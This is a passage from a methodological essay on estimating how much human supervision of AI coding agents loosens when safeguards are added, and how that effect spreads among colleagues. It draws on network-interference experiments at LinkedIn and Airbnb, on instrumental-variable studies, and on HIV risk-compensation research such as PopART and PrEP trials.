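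4. Estimate the effect separately in each part, and subtract one estimate from the other.

If nobody's assignment affects anybody else, both parts estimate the same effect, and the difference between their estimates should be close to zero. A large difference is evidence of interference. The test doesn't require a model of how influence travels or a map of who knows whom. When the clusters are firms, it amounts to a saturation design in which some firms have 0% of their users treated, some have 100%, and the rest have about 50%.

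The test statistic is

**T = (user-level estimate − clustered estimate) / √(SE_user² + SE_cluster²)**

where SE is each estimate's standard error. With a normal approximation, a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. A more cautious rule that doesn't assume a normal distribution requires 4.47.

Pouget-Abadie and colleagues also calculate how large the difference should be if influence grows in proportion to the share of treated contacts. It is roughly the influence of having all contacts treated, multiplied by the share of a person's contacts who are in the same cluster. In the invented firm, where colleagues can add as much as 20 points to the unattended share, the difference would be 20 points if clusters contained whole firms and 10 points if they were teams containing half of each person's contacts.

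LinkedIn ran the test in 2016 on two changes to the algorithm that ranks posts in members' feeds. *Detecting Network Effects*, by Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, reports the results. The outcome was the number of sessions in which a member actively engaged with the feed. The first experiment covered 20% of members for two weeks and found no significant difference between the clustered and user-level estimates. The second covered 36% for four weeks. With members' earlier behaviour subtracted, its clustered estimate was 0.54 and its user-level estimate was 0.21, with a p-value of 0.048 for the difference. LinkedIn rescaled the estimates to keep the real figures private.

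This p-value is hard to reconcile with the same table's difference of 0.33 and standard deviation of that difference of 0.57, which imply a p-value of about 0.57. The first experiment's figures match its p-values, so the second experiment's figures may contain a scaling or printing error. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.048, but for an experiment they date to August 2016, the month of Saveski and colleagues' first experiment. The two papers probably describe the same marginal positive result.

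Even with millions of members, the test had little power. Only about 21% of connections in the second experiment were between members of the same cluster, so by the formula above, the test could pick up only about a fifth of members' influence on each other. The clustered estimates were also much noisier. In the first experiment, their standard deviation was about five times the user-level estimate's, even after the adjustment for earlier behaviour.

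Firms contain far more of their employees' working relationships than LinkedIn's clusters do, but a study will include fewer firms than LinkedIn had clusters. In a study of 40 firms with 100 users each, 20 firms in each part of the experiment and an ICC of 0.05, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, based on the standard errors calculated earlier for 20 firms. The test would detect a spillover of 20 points about 95% of the time, but one of 10 points only 43% of the time. Under the cautious rule, it would detect even the 20-point spillover less than a fifth of the time. A non-significant result from a study of this size is therefore a poor reason to assume that colleagues don't influence each other.

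Pouget-Abadie and colleagues report much higher power in simulations with 40 clusters of 1,000 people. When 40% of contacts were in the same cluster, the test almost always detected influence a fifth as large as the direct effect. But their simulated people had nothing in common apart from the treatment, which is unrealistic for developers who share an administrator.

### The Airbnb fee experiment

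Airbnb used the same comparison to measure how far interference distorts an estimate. For six days in March 2019, it raised guest fees on some long-standing listings and lowered them on others. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.6 million of these listings, grouped into clusters of up to 1,000 that guests tended to view in the same search. Airbnb assigned fees listing by listing in a quarter of the clusters and gave every listing within each of the other clusters the same assignment.

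| Assignment | Estimated effect of higher fees |
|---|---|
| By listing | 0.345 fewer bookings per listing |
| By cluster | 0.277 fewer bookings per listing |
| Difference | 0.068, or 19.76% of the listing-level estimate |

The 19.76% estimate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Holtz and colleagues call it a lower bound on the interference bias, because guests also compare listings from different clusters and the clustered estimate doesn't remove the bias this causes. They suggest that guests who saw a mixture of fees moved their bookings from the treated listings to the cheaper control listings, which made the fee increase look more damaging than it would be if everybody's fees went up.

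The estimate depends on the analysis. An earlier version, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), put the share at 32.60%. It also used a second experiment to show how hard interference is to detect when researchers have to analyse people by the treatment they were assigned instead of the one they received. Researchers face the same difficulty with safeguards that developers can switch off.

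Airbnb's 20% is a poor guide to spillover among developers, because it comes from competition. Only 21.3% of hosts opened the page of another host's listing in their own area in the month before the experiment. In an office, the main concern is imitation, which affects the comparison differently depending on the outcome measured. In the invented firm, the user-level estimate is too small for the unattended share (10 points instead of 30) and too large for the reduction in harm (0.7 instead of 0.4). Only the second error is in the same direction as Airbnb's. Researchers should therefore run the comparison separately for behaviour and harm.

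### Randomisation tests for interference

Often the only data available come from an experiment that assigned users individually, with no clustered part to compare. Researchers can still look for spillover in these data with a randomisation test. In the basic version, they calculate some measure of the treatment's effect, then repeat the random assignment on a computer thousands of times, recalculating the measure each time while leaving everyone's outcome unchanged. If few of the simulated results are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (Guo, Lee and Toulis, 2025) adapts this test for machine learning.

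Keeping the outcomes fixed while reshuffling the assignments is valid only if the safeguards affected no one. A significant result could therefore come from the users' own safeguards, their colleagues' safeguards or both. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (Zhong, 2025) isolates the effect of colleagues' safeguards by limiting which outcomes the test uses. If colleagues have no influence, a developer without the safeguard would have behaved the same under any assignment that still left that developer without it, but how the developer would have behaved with it is unknown.

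Suppose four developers work in two pairs, Ana with Ben and Carl with Dina, and the lottery gives the safeguard to Ana. One imaginary repeat of the lottery gives it to Carl instead. The test uses only Ben and Dina, because only they lack the safeguard in both cases. The measure is the unattended share of the developer with a protected partner minus that of the other, so it is Ben's minus Dina's in the real assignment and Dina's minus Ben's in the imaginary one. With hundreds of pairs and thousands of repeats, researchers count how often the imaginary difference is at least as large as the real one. A small proportion is evidence of spillover onto unprotected users.

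The test works in small samples and makes few assumptions about the network, though Zhong notes that it can be conservative. It can also change a study's conclusions. In an experiment that increased police patrols on high-crime streets in Bogotá, the original analysis found that property crime, but not violent crime, moved to nearby streets. Using the test, Zhong found some displacement of violent crime, significant only at the 10% level, and no significant displacement of property crime.

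Like other comparisons between users in one firm, though, the test can't detect an administrator's change to everyone's rules.

### Why colleagues behave alike

Most firms adopted or banned auto mode for their own reasons, not by random assignment, and researchers can see only that people in the same team tend to supervise their agents in similar ways. If Ana and Ben are teammates who supervise alike, Ben may have copied Ana. They may have been alike from the start, because relaxed people choose to work together or because their manager hires relaxed people. Or something may have affected them both, such as a new policy or a training day.

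In *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, Taylor and Eckles (2017) warn that similarity and shared outside events can substantially bias estimates of influence from observational data. Microsoft's figures on engineers who tried an agent after their colleagues did, described earlier, have this problem.

It is tempting to regress each developer's unattended share on the average of the team and read the slope as influence. If the average includes the developer, the slope is exactly 1 in any data set, which says nothing about anybody's behaviour. Leaving the developer out of the average avoids this, but similarity still produces a slope. With n people per group and no influence between them at all, the expected slope is

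**Slope = ICC / (ICC + (1 − ICC)/(n − 1))**

The slope is 0.5 in teams of ten with an ICC of 0.10, and 0.84 in firms of 100 with an ICC of 0.05. From the second slope, an analyst could easily conclude that developers adopt more than four fifths of any change in their colleagues' habits, even if their habits are similar only because they share an administrator.

The slope is still hard to interpret when teammates do influence each other. If Ana affects Ben, then Ben also affects Ana, and the team's average is partly a result of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Economists call this the reflection problem.

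Controlling for job, seniority and past behaviour removes only the similarity that those variables capture. Comparing each team with itself over time removes whatever stays constant, but a policy change in March still affects everyone in March. Timing offers a clue, since Ben can't have copied something Ana did later, but even if Ana acted first, she may just have noticed the new policy sooner. A regression of Ben's behaviour on his colleagues' *assignment* would settle the matter if a lottery decided who got the safeguard, because the lottery's outcome can't depend on Ben's habits or on anything else that happened in the office.

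### When control firms catch up

Researchers can also compare how outcomes changed at firms that adopted a safeguard with how they changed over the same period at firms that didn't. Subtracting the control firms' change from the adopters' change removes lasting differences between the two groups. Because this method compares whole firms, its estimate includes any effects that spread among colleagues.

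The measured change in behaviour shrinks when control firms adopt the same policy or copy its looser rules, just as it does in a randomised trial when the control group gets the treatment. Suppose full adoption raises the unattended share by 30 points and 40% of the control firms turn the safeguard on during the year. By December, the measured difference is 18 points. Unless researchers know which control firms adopted the safeguard and when, they can't tell whether a small difference reflects a small effect or adoption among the controls. If they do know, they can stop using each firm as a control from the date it adopted, although the firms that remain may be the strictest.

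Firms that have already adopted also make poor controls for later adopters, because their habits may still be changing. Suppose adoption raises a firm's unattended share by 10 points in the first three months, while the share at a firm that adopted six months earlier is still rising by 5 points in the same quarter as a result of its own adoption. Comparing the two gives an estimated effect of 5 points, half the true figure.

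A deeper problem is that firms choose when to adopt. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 firms, some of which bought the coding assistant GitHub Copilot after its business launch in January 2023. The eventual buyers had hired faster than the other firms during the 2021 boom and slowed down more sharply in 2022. Simple before-and-after comparisons around each firm's purchase therefore linked Copilot to both 5.1% less technical hiring and 1.8% more technical staff, and neither was a reliable estimate of the tool's effect.

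### GitHub's contract reviews

Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using a source of variation that firms didn't choose. Every firm in their sample already used GitHub to store and manage code, under a contract with scheduled reviews. Adding Copilot was easier at a review, because the legal, security and purchasing staff were already meeting. GitHub had recorded the review dates by December 2022, before the product launched. Some firms were due for review in early 2023 and others much later, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

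The review date then served as an instrument, as random assignment does when some firms refuse a safeguard. Six months after a review, firms were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and after twelve months the gap was 19.3 points. Dividing the review's effect on hiring by its effect on adoption gives an estimate of Copilot's effect on hiring at firms that adopted earlier because of the review. One year after the review, Copilot had lowered these firms' quarterly technical hiring by 29%.

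Several checks support the design. In the months before a review, about 4% of the firms that hadn't yet adopted Copilot did so each month. That rate didn't rise as the review approached, but it jumped in the month of the review. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring. Firms with early and late reviews were similar in most respects, though the early ones were larger because GitHub's sales staff had signed the biggest accounts early in the year. Adding separate time trends by firm size didn't change the results. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the study relied on the company's records.

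The study says nothing about supervision, but its approach could apply to safeguards. Raymond and Dillon themselves suggest using contract cycles to study later AI products. An instrument for permission policy would have to meet these conditions:

1. It changes policy substantially. A review mattered for Copilot because buying software is slow, whereas an administrator can edit managed settings in an afternoon, so contract dates may barely affect them.
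2. The dates were set before anyone knew about the safeguard, and firms don't change their policies early in anticipation.
3. Without the safeguard, firms with early and late dates would have followed the same trend in supervision.
4. It affects supervision only through the policy. Vendors also use reviews to sell better models and larger usage budgets, either of which could change how people supervise.
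5. It doesn't make any firm adopt the safeguard later than it otherwise would.
6. Control firms don't copy the policy or adopt it unnoticed. Raymond and Dillon could argue that few firms had a rival assistant, since Copilot had little competition among businesses until mid-2025. That argument no longer works for firms that run several agents.
7. The effect depends on whether a firm has the safeguard now, not on how long it has had it.

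The last condition, which Raymond and Dillon also need for their estimate, is the least plausible for offsetting. If habits loosen over months, a firm that adopted eleven months ago will differ from one that adopted last week, and the estimate blends the two.

A contract review seems likely to fail the first and fourth conditions. A better candidate is a rollout in which a vendor switches on a new safeguard for existing customers in batches, ordered by something unrelated to their behaviour, such as the last digit of an account number. The staggered change of default in August and September 2026 came close, but Anthropic ordered it by plan, and firms on different plans differed in too many other ways.

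Instruments also need many firms. If reaching the date raises adoption by 19.3 percentage points, the standard error is about five times what it would be if every firm followed its assignment, so matching that precision would take about 27 times as many firms. The method therefore suits a vendor like GitHub, which has thousands of business customers, much better than researchers who have recruited 40 firms.

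### Reporting a range for offsetting

A firm without a clustered experiment or a good instrument may have only a user-level trial and some idea of how strongly colleagues influence each other. It can still report a range for the offset share to show how uncertain the estimate is.

In the invented firm's trial, where half the users had the safeguard, the unattended share was 30% in the control group and 40% in the treated group, so the direct effect b is 0.10. Let g be the amount that colleagues' safeguards add to the unattended share at full adoption, and assume that it builds up in proportion to the number of colleagues who have one. Half of g was present during the trial, so the share would be 0.30 − g/2 if nobody had the safeguard and 0.40 + g/2 if everybody did. With the harm rates from the same example, the definition of the offset share gives

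**Offset share = 2(b + g) / (1.6 − g)**

The researchers then state a range for g, preferably before they see the results. If they think colleagues could make each other more careful by up to 10 points or more careless by up to 20, the offset share could be from 0 to 43%.

| Assumed influence of colleagues (g) | Offset share | With sampling error in b (6 to 14 points) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 0% | −5% to 5% |
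| 0 | 12.5% | 7.5% to 17.5% |
| 10 points | 27% | 21% to 32% |
| 20 points | 43% | 37% to 49% |

The answer changes far more from row to row than from column to column. A larger trial would narrow the last column and leave the others unchanged. An ordinary analysis reports only the second row, which amounts to assuming that colleagues have no influence.

Logs from before the trial can narrow the range. Suppose 20% of sessions ran unattended before the trial, compared with 30% in the control group during it. If treated colleagues caused all of that rise, g is 20 points. If a general trend towards looser supervision caused up to 6 points of it, the baseline could be as high as 26% and g as low as 8 points. The offset share is then between 24% and 43%, which excludes the ordinary analysis's estimate of 12.5%.

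Researchers also have to allow for an administrator who loosens the rules only after the full rollout. If that could raise the unattended share by another 10 points, the upper end rises from 43% to 57%.

A firm can also calculate how much influence would change its decision. If it would keep human review whenever offsetting removed more than half of the safeguard's benefit, the formula gives a critical value of 24 points for g. The security team may find it easier to judge whether colleagues influence each other that much than to give a single best guess.

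## What health research found when risk compensation could spread through a community

HIV researchers have also had to work out how much people with protection influence people without it. Someone who takes pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug that prevents HIV infection, may use condoms less. People who don't take it may also use them less, because HIV seems less of a threat or because condoms are no longer expected. *Individual versus community-level risk compensation following preexposure prophylaxis of HIV* (Holt and Murphy, 2017) distinguishes these two responses. It also reports that many studies of risk compensation don't measure whether people felt safer, so the behaviour they record could have changed for another reason.

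### What the circumcision models predicted

Trials in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda found that circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman by about 60%. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* (2009) describes how experts convened by UNAIDS, the World Health Organization and a South African modelling centre compared six models of large circumcision programmes. The models predicted one fewer infection over ten years for every five to 15 men circumcised. The predicted benefit changed little if only circumcised men and their partners took more risk, but was substantially smaller if risk-taking rose across the whole adult population.

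The review doesn't report how much smaller, and only two of the models covered the population-wide case, but an example shows why the two cases differ. Suppose an uncircumcised man's risk is 1 and a circumcised man's is 0.4. If half of all men are circumcised, the average risk is 0.7, a reduction of 0.3. If circumcised men then increase their exposure by 25%, their risk rises to 0.5 and the average to 0.75, so the offset share is 0.05/0.3, or 17%. If uncircumcised men also increase their exposure by 25%, the average rises to 0.875 and the offset share to 58%. The offset grows this much because the same 25% increase adds 0.25 to an uncircumcised man's risk, compared with 0.1 for a circumcised man.

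With p as the share of men circumcised, e as the protection (0.6) and x as the increase in exposure (0.25), the general formulas are:

**Offset share, circumcised men only = x(1 − e) / e**

**Offset share, all men = x(1 − pe) / (pe)**

| Share of men circumcised | Only circumcised men take more risk | All men take more risk |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 17% | 100% |
| Half | 17% | 58% |
| All | 17% | 17% |

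A study comparing circumcised with uncircumcised men would detect risk compensation if only circumcised men took more risks, but would miss the larger problem of all men doing so. In the first case, circumcised men take 25% more risk than the others. In the second, the two groups still behave alike, and circumcised men still have 40% of the others' risk of infection. The study would then find no risk compensation, even if a third of men were circumcised and the added risk-taking had cancelled the whole benefit. Comparing staff who have a safeguard with staff who don't would likewise miss the effect of an administrator loosening the rules for everyone.

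This arithmetic leaves out onward transmission, which the models include. *Understanding the Impact of Male Circumcision Interventions on the Spread of HIV* predicts fewer infections among women and uncircumcised men as well, because they meet fewer infected partners. Risk compensation can even reduce infections in a model. In *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation*, Jenness, Sharma and colleagues (2017) simulated men who became eligible for PrEP because they had stopped using condoms. More men then took the drug, and infections fell. This result requires a programme that reliably protects people once they start taking risks.

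The models show what would happen if risk-taking spread, but not whether it does. The circumcision trials found little or no risk compensation among newly circumcised men, who had also received intensive health education. Because those trials randomised individuals, they could not establish whether risk-taking spread through the wider population.

### The PopART trial

The HPTN 071 (PopART) trial randomised whole communities. It ran from 2013 to 2018 in 12 communities in Zambia and nine in South Africa, with about a million inhabitants in total. The researchers grouped the communities into seven sets of three with similar locations and HIV rates, then randomly assigned one community in each set to each of the three arms.

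In two of the arms, health workers visited every household once a year to offer HIV testing, condoms, advice and referrals, including for circumcision. In the first, everyone who tested positive could start treatment immediately, and treatment also makes people less likely to infect others. In the second, treatment followed local guidelines, which at first restricted it to some patients. The third arm received standard care.

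Wilson, Donnell and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of universal testing and treatment on sexual risk behaviour*, examined whether people responded by taking more sexual risk, a secondary outcome they had chosen before seeing the data. They followed 38,474 randomly chosen adults aged 18 to 44, of whom 20,422 (53%) completed the 36-month visit. Because the sample came from the whole community, the researchers could detect changes among people who never used the services.

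The researchers predicted how many people in each community would report a behaviour, given their age and sex and, where available, how common the behaviour was at the start. They then compared the ratio of actual to predicted numbers between communities in the same set. In the table, a figure above 1 means more of the outcome than under standard care. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

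| Outcome | Visits and immediate treatment | Visits and treatment by local guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| More than one partner in the past year | 0.63 (0.30–1.33) | 1.05 (0.50–2.19) |
| No condom at last sex | 0.80 (0.64–0.99) | 0.94 (0.76–1.17) |
| Currently pregnant | 1.00 (0.79–1.26) | 0.96 (0.76–1.21) |
| First sex during the trial | 1.00 (0.85–1.17) | 1.00 (0.85–1.18) |
| New herpes simplex type 2 infection | 0.89 (0.73–1.08) | 0.76 (0.63–0.92) |

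Wilson and colleagues report no evidence of risk compensation. The condom results support this fairly well, since the intervals allow at most a 17% increase in sex without a condom. The results for multiple partners are much weaker evidence, because few people reported having more than one, each arm had only seven communities, and the interval for the guideline arm includes a doubling.

Four of the five outcomes rely on what people told an interviewer. People may hide behaviour they expect others to disapprove of, and a year of visits from health workers with condoms could make them more inclined to do so. This would hide risk compensation in the arms where it might occur. The trial used separate interviewers to reduce this problem. It also tested blood for herpes simplex virus type 2 (HSV-2), a sexually transmitted infection that can be detected without relying on what people report.

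In interviews, people in the immediate-treatment arm reported significantly less sex without a condom, but blood tests showed no significant fall in their HSV-2 infections. In the guideline arm, HSV-2 infections fell significantly but reported sex without a condom did not. Wilson and colleagues suggest inaccurate reporting as one possible reason for the mismatch.

HSV-2 infection also depends on more than sexual behaviour. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* reviews evidence that circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching it. Since PopART's health workers referred men for circumcision, infections could have fallen without any change in sexual behaviour, and that fall could have hidden some extra risk-taking.

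People in the PopART communities also had limited reason to feel safer, because few knew at the start that successful treatment stops someone from passing on HIV, and the trial didn't promote the idea widely. The difference between the arms shrank because both countries adopted universal treatment in 2016, so the standard-care arm had it for at least 11 months before the final visits. Offering testing and counselling to the research sample in every arm narrowed the difference further. The trial tested protection combined with advice and free condoms, and the advice and condoms may have cancelled out some risk compensation. A firm that introduced a safeguard along with training on reviewing an agent's work would be a closer parallel than one that only switched the safeguard on.

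### Trials in which nobody knows who has protection

Most early trials of PrEP gave half the participants the drug and half a placebo, an inactive pill that looks the same, without telling them which they had. If participants took more risk because they might be protected, both groups would do so equally, and comparing them would not show the increase. Dunn and Glidden (2015), in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, add that following one group over time doesn't solve the problem. Trial participants don't know whether they have the drug or whether it works, so their behavior may not match that of patients who know they are taking an effective one.

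Researchers on one of these trials, iPrEx, tried to get around this by comparing people according to which pill they believed they had. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* reports that participants' belief that they had the drug was not associated with an increase in receptive anal sex without a condom (risk ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). But 1,429 participants made no guess, which left only 776 for the comparison. The two groups also differed before they took the first pill. Those who thought they had the drug had reported an average of 12.8 partners, compared with 7.7 for those who thought they had the placebo.

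A better solution is to tell participants what they are getting. *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* describes a trial in England that randomly assigned 544 men to start PrEP immediately or a year later. After a year, the groups did not differ in their number of partners, though there was marginal evidence that more men in the immediate group had receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners. Doctors diagnosed other bacterial sexually transmitted infections in 57% of the immediate group and 50% of the deferred group, but they had tested the immediate group more often, and adjusting for this removed the evidence of a difference. A safeguard trial could have the same problem if the classifier logs dangerous actions in the treated arm and nothing logs them in the control arm.

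*Risk compensation and STI incidence in PrEP programmes* reviews the wider literature. Condom use and infections didn't change in the placebo-controlled studies, but some studies in which people knew they had the drug found more sex without condoms and more infections.

According to *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers*, risk compensation occurs only if people are aware of the protection, feel safer because of it, want to take more risk and are able to. If a vendor tests a safeguard without telling anybody, and it never visibly blocks anything, the first condition isn't met, so the trial measures the safeguard's effect when behaviour doesn't change. In the invented firm, the trial would show harm falling from 1.4 to 0.7, but not that it rises to 1.0 once the staff know about the safeguard.

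That makes a hidden trial a poor test of offsetting but a good way to estimate H\*. If the silent arm of the three-arm trial described earlier also hid the safeguard from users, researchers could estimate H₀, H\* and H₁ from the three arms and use them to calculate the offset share. But a classifier is harder to hide than a drug. Developers will notice when it blocks their agent, and even if they don't, they may relax after several months without an accident. If the consent form says that a safeguard *may* be active, both groups could relax a little, as in a placebo trial.

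### Did the change spread to men without the drug?

PROUD randomised individuals, so it can't show whether men outside the trial changed their behaviour too. The best-known evidence on that comes from Melbourne and Sydney, where PrEP use rose quickly. *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*, by Holt, Lea and colleagues, analysed surveys of 16,827 gay and bisexual men with casual partners.

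| Share of all men surveyed | 2013 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always used condoms with casual partners | 46% | 42% | 31% |
| On PrEP, had sex without a condom | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| HIV-negative or untested, not on PrEP, had sex without a condom | 30% | 31% | 29% |

(The counts printed with the 2013 condom figure give 51%, so the fall may have been larger.)

UNSW's *Lancet HIV paper garners international attention* (2018), from the university behind the study, says that condom use also declined among men not taking PrEP. The last row is consistent with this even though it barely changes, because it gives a share of *all* men, and two different histories could produce it. Perhaps 15 of every 100 men replaced condoms with PrEP, and nobody else changed. Or perhaps 15 men who already had sex without condoms started PrEP, while a similar number of condom users gave up condoms without taking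 the drug. Only the second is spillover, and it leaves the men who gave up condoms unprotected. The surveys did not follow the same men over time, so the totals can't show which happened.

Interviews suggest that some spread is plausible. In *What does PrEP mean for 'safe sex' norms?*, Haire, Murphy and colleagues (2021) interviewed 31 gay men in Sydney and found that condoms had become less central to how the men thought about safety. Some promoted PrEP among their friends, and not taking it seemed to carry more stigma than taking it.

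*Correlations between community-level HIV preexposure prophylaxis coverage and individual-level sexual behaviors* (2022), an American study, comes closer to the saturation analysis described earlier because it compares areas with different PrEP coverage while adjusting for each man's own use. Coverage ranged from 10.3% in Philadelphia to 38.9% in San Francisco. Higher coverage was associated with more current partners, with an adjusted rate ratio of 1.73, but the 95% credible interval of 0.92 to 3.44 includes no association. Most of the correlations between coverage and behaviour disappeared once the analysis adjusted for men's own PrEP use. The remaining correlations could reflect spillover, or PrEP may have spread fastest in cities where men already had more partners.

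### How far firms resemble these communities

The largest difference is that a firm's administrator can change how all of its agents run at once. PopART's communities averaged nearly 50,000 people, and nobody could change all of their sexual behaviour in that way. The closest equivalent was the 2016 change in treatment guidelines, which altered the care people received but left their behaviour up to them. PopART's results are therefore some evidence about how attitudes spread between people, but almost none about how an administrator's policy reaction would affect a firm.

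Incentives differ too, which is a reason to expect more offsetting in firms than in HIV prevention. Someone who stops using condoms risks their own health, whereas a developer who stops checking an agent may finish work sooner, and the employer or its customers would bear much of any damage.

Sex workers in Dakar offer a partial test because they can charge more for sex without a condom, which gives them a financial reason to use condoms less when they take PrEP to prevent HIV. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, randomly assigned 500 women to an immediate or a delayed referral for PrEP. Immediate referral raised the share using PrEP by 34.5 percentage points and the share who reported using a condom with all of their last three clients by 11.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 21.2). However, the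 analysis included only 308 of the 500 women, the follow-up lasted three to eight months, and women on PrEP may have overstated their condom use.

The harms also spread differently. One HIV infection can lead to others, so the effect of a small change in risk-taking or a small gain in protection can grow over the years. A deleted file doesn't cause more deletions, although a single bad command on a shared database can hurt the whole firm at once. The size of an effect in an HIV model is therefore a poor forecast of its size with agents, even where people respond in the same way.
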